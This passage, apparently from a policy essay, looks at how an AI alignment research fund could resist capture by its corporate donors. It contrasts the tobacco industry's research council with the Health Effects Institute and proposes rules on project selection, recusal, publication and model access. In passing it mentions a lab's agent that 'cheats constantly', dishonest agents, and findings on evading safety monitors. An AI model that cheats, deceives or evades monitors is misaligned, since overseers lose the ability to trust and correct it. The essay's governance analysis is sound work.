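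Much of this was respectable science, but a large part concerned the basic biology of cancer and other diseases and did little to establish how cigarettes affected smokers. The companies could still cite the research as proof that the question was open. When they wanted research that was more useful to them, their lawyers could choose "special projects" that bypassed the advisory board. The companies agreed to close the council in their 1998 settlement with American states, and in 2006 a federal judge found that they had used it as part of a long fraud on the public.

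Most of the grantees were not dishonest. A survey published in 1991 by Cummings and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of scientists with council grants believed that smoking caused serious and often fatal disease. The companies did not need to change the scientists' minds, because the companies had already decided which questions to fund.

A scientific board is therefore not enough to protect a fund. An alignment fund with honest reviewers could also be captured if its donors set the topics and kept a separate route for funding projects they wanted. The Alignment Project differs from the council in important ways. A government leads it, its topics include dangerous behaviour by the donors' own products, and companies supply only part of the money.

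### The Health Effects Institute

Carmakers have also paid for research on the harm their products do, with much better results. In 1980 the EPA and the motor industry chartered the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to study air pollution, according to the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). They share the cost, and the EPA's portion was $25 million for 2015 to 2020.

HEI grew out of distrust between regulators and industry, as its then president, Dan Greenbaum, explained in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. Sponsors can comment on the priorities HEI sets in its five-year plans, but they take no part in choosing studies, overseeing them or reviewing the results. One committee of scientists selects the research, and another reviews it when it is finished. HEI publishes the results, whichever side they help, along with the reviewers'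 comments.

The Health Effects Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policies* require its researchers to disclose actual and potential conflicts, and also cover reviewers, advisers and committee members. Within six years of the institute's founding, when 24 manufacturers were helping to fund it, Congress asked GAO to examine its structure, its controls and the credibility of its research (GAO, *Air Quality Standards*, 1986).

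Greenbaum counts nearly 400 studies and reviews over HEI's history, but the best test of the institute's independence came in the late 1990s. Two large American studies had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and the EPA had used them to justify stricter limits. Industry groups attacked the studies and demanded the raw data. HEI chose a new team, got it access to the confidential records, and published its reanalysis in 2000. The team broadly confirmed the original findings, although polluting industries had hoped for a different result.

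HEI's approach would need changes to suit AI. The reanalysis took about three years, and by then a frontier model would be long out of date. Carmakers also had a strong reason to take part, because American law made them responsible for showing that their emissions controls were safe, and the EPA was going to regulate them either way. They could accept an unwelcome HEI study in exchange for evidence the regulator would trust. AI labs face no equivalent regulator in the United States, so a lab that disliked the results could leave.

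### Safeguards for an alignment fund

The easiest rule to copy from HEI is that companies that fund the research don't choose the projects. Companies would pay into a common pool before the call opened, comment publicly on the research priorities, and have no say after that. The Alignment Project would have to stop corporate partners from scoring applications, although it could still let a body such as CIFAR reserve its money for Canadian researchers. Some companies might give less, but the fund would be better off without money from any company that would pay only in return for a vote on projects.

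Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest leaves the decision to others. Li's study of NIH reviewers suggests that a panel loses expertise this way. Recusal also requires a workable definition of a conflict, because almost any alignment project could affect OpenAI in some way. A narrow rule might ask panel members to step aside when a project tests their own company's models or competes directly with its methods, but let them answer factual questions in writing. The fund would publish each recusal so readers could see how often it happened.

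**Publication rights.** Researchers also need to know before they start that a company cannot suppress their results. The tobacco council funded Freddy Homburger, a scientist, to expose hamsters to cigarette smoke. He later said its officials pressed him to avoid the word "cancer" in his paper and threatened to end his funding. The Alignment Project's case-by-case limits on publication leave a young researcher in a weak position to object. A standard contract could give a lab 60 days to point out trade secrets or security risks, but no power over the conclusions. Some findings would be dangerous to publish in full, such as instructions for evading a safety monitor. AISI should decide how much of these to publish, since the lab may have other reasons for wanting silence.

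Guaranteed access to models would probably be the most useful safeguard, but it is also the hardest to obtain. The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for data that the largest online platforms hold. A national regulator vets the researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. This system started only in late 2025, so it has little track record. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose AI models to evaluate them, but gives university researchers no such right. Britain would need new legislation to secure access even for AISI, and that legislation might not achieve much if the White House told American companies to refuse.

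A fund could use contracts to partly protect grantees from losing access to a lab's models after reporting unfavorable results. Any lab that joined as a partner would promise the same access to every grantee who needed it, for the whole project, whatever the early results showed. A scientist could then report in the first year that a lab's agent cheats constantly and still be able to study the agent in the second.

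Public computing reduces dependence on the companies for experiments that do not need a secret model. NSF opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, and one of the bills that the House Science Committee approved in June would make such a resource permanent. But the pilot still depends on companies to a lesser degree, since Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among its donors. Credits from a company usually work only on that company's service. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the lab's own training platform and lists research directions it finds promising. The lab says the list is deliberately incomplete, and the offer is not sinister, but a field that relied on such credits would do most of its experiments on whatever the donors chose to provide.

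With publicly owned chips, researchers could instead download open-weight models, which anyone can run and modify, and test them without permission. Our scientist could build and check most of a method for catching dishonest agents this way, but would still need a lab's permission to test it on the agents the lab plans to release next month.
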